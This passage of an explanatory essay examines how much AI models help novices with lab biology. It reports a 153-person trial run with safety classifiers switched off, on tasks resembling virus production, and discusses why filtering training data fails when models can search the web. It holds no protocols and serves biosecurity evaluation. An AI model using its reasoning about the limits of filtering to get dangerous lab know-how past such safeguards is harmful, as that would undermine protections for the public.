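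Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their measurements of how much the saved programs helped are rough. Three comparison runs that started without the programs took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long, and the operator stopped a fourth after the robot cracked a mould. Setting up a new laboratory is slow. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that connecting instruments, procedures and data still takes a lot of engineering for each kind of chemistry. In another test that Xu and colleagues cite, agents sent 607 protocols to an automated chemistry laboratory, and experts judged only about a quarter of them executable.

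### A trial with 153 beginners

Anyone without a robot has to do the laboratory work themselves, so it matters whether a model can guide a beginner through it. Earlier laboratory experiments had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

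The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants spent four hours a day in a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no laboratory instruction. Their five tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes accurately to growing human cells, together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

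The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This one-person difference is no evidence that AI made people worse, and only weak evidence that it didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

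Growing cells gave clearer results, because many more people managed it. In the AI group 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those with only the internet. If AI had no effect, a gap that large in its favour would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. More than half of the internet-only group learned the task, although the researchers had expected it to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognising healthy cells by eye.

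Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they decided on after seeing the results. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have lowered the success rate. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, leading at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. AI most plausibly gave a modest benefit that the trial was too small to measure precisely.

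The models used in the study are now old. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that newer models could do, especially models that can operate laboratory equipment.

### High marks, modest help

The small benefit surprised people because models already did very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, o3, one of the models used in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Beginners also gain much more from models on written tests than they did in the trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models answered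 biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores.

Written troubleshooting questions don't test whether someone can notice what matters and describe it in the right terms, because the expert who wrote the question has already done both. A beginner with a dish of dying cells may not realise that anything is wrong. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

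*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations. The 2025 models often gave wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use, while models from 2026 were more accurate. At least part of the barrier was therefore ordinary knowledge that the models lacked at the time, rather than tacit knowledge. A repeat of the trial with current models would probably show a larger benefit, though better advice doesn't guarantee that novices will get better results.

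Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar gap among researchers, who use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks meant to be closer to that work. They are based on raw experimental data because real experiments fail and produce ambiguous images that rarely appear in published papers.

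### What a search engine puts back

Coscientist shows how readily a search tool can replace missing knowledge. Boiko and colleagues asked several models how to make seven common substances, including aspirin and ibuprofen, and graded the answers from 1 to 5. Every model without web access got ibuprofen wrong. Only GPT-4 with web access gave an acceptable answer, and it got full marks every time on four other substances. On the other two, both very common chemicals, it did worse than some models without web access, so searching can also make answers worse.

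The robot's heating module is a closer parallel to filtering, because GPT-4's training data contained nothing about it. The model first guessed a command incorrectly, then read the manual and fixed the program. Boiko and colleagues also had GPT-4 write instructions for a commercial laboratory in a specialised language it had never learned. With the documentation, it wrote a program that successfully analysed a caffeine sample. In both cases the documents were missing from training by accident, and the model could complete the task once it was given them.

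Filtering text out of a model's training data achieves little if the text is online and the model can search for it. The *Deep Ignorance* models could use a passage they were given, and a search agent can also find the passage. It may not know the right technical terms at first, but it can learn them from the first few pages and search again. A developer can restrict the search tool in a service it runs, but not after publishing the model's weights, because anyone can then connect the model to a search engine.

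Filtering training data does more when the removed text is hard to find elsewhere. Training data can include scanned books, licensed journals and web pages that have since disappeared. A model trained on these could give a user information that no search would turn up, and filtering them out would prevent that. A developer with limited time might therefore do better to look for rare dangerous documents than to delete every copy of a common one. For the same reason, it helps to keep dangerous findings off the web in the first place, which makes them harder for both people and models to find.

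Both groups in the trial with beginners could search the web, so the trial helps to show how much a filter could achieve. A filter can at most remove the advantage a model gives over the web alone, and the best estimate of that advantage was 1.4-fold for those beginners and models. Newer models probably offer more, but some of their help consists of planning, reading and explaining, which they would still be able to do if one subject were filtered out of their training data.

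Search also makes it harder to claim that a model worked something out on its own. For the first three rounds of the protein project, GPT-5 had no internet access and hadn't been given the paper describing the best published method. It still suggested several of the ingredients behind that paper's savings. It may not have rederived them, because it had probably learned from decades of earlier research on the same problem. Its results improved sharply in the fourth round, when it had both the paper and internet access. But Smith and colleagues introduced the better DNA and cell extract at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from reading. Repeating the round without the paper would have helped to separate these effects.

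Web search doesn't help with a decision that nobody has written about. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the private records of real drug and genetics projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The criteria reflected what the laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so. A user would need expertise in the field to supply such a hint.
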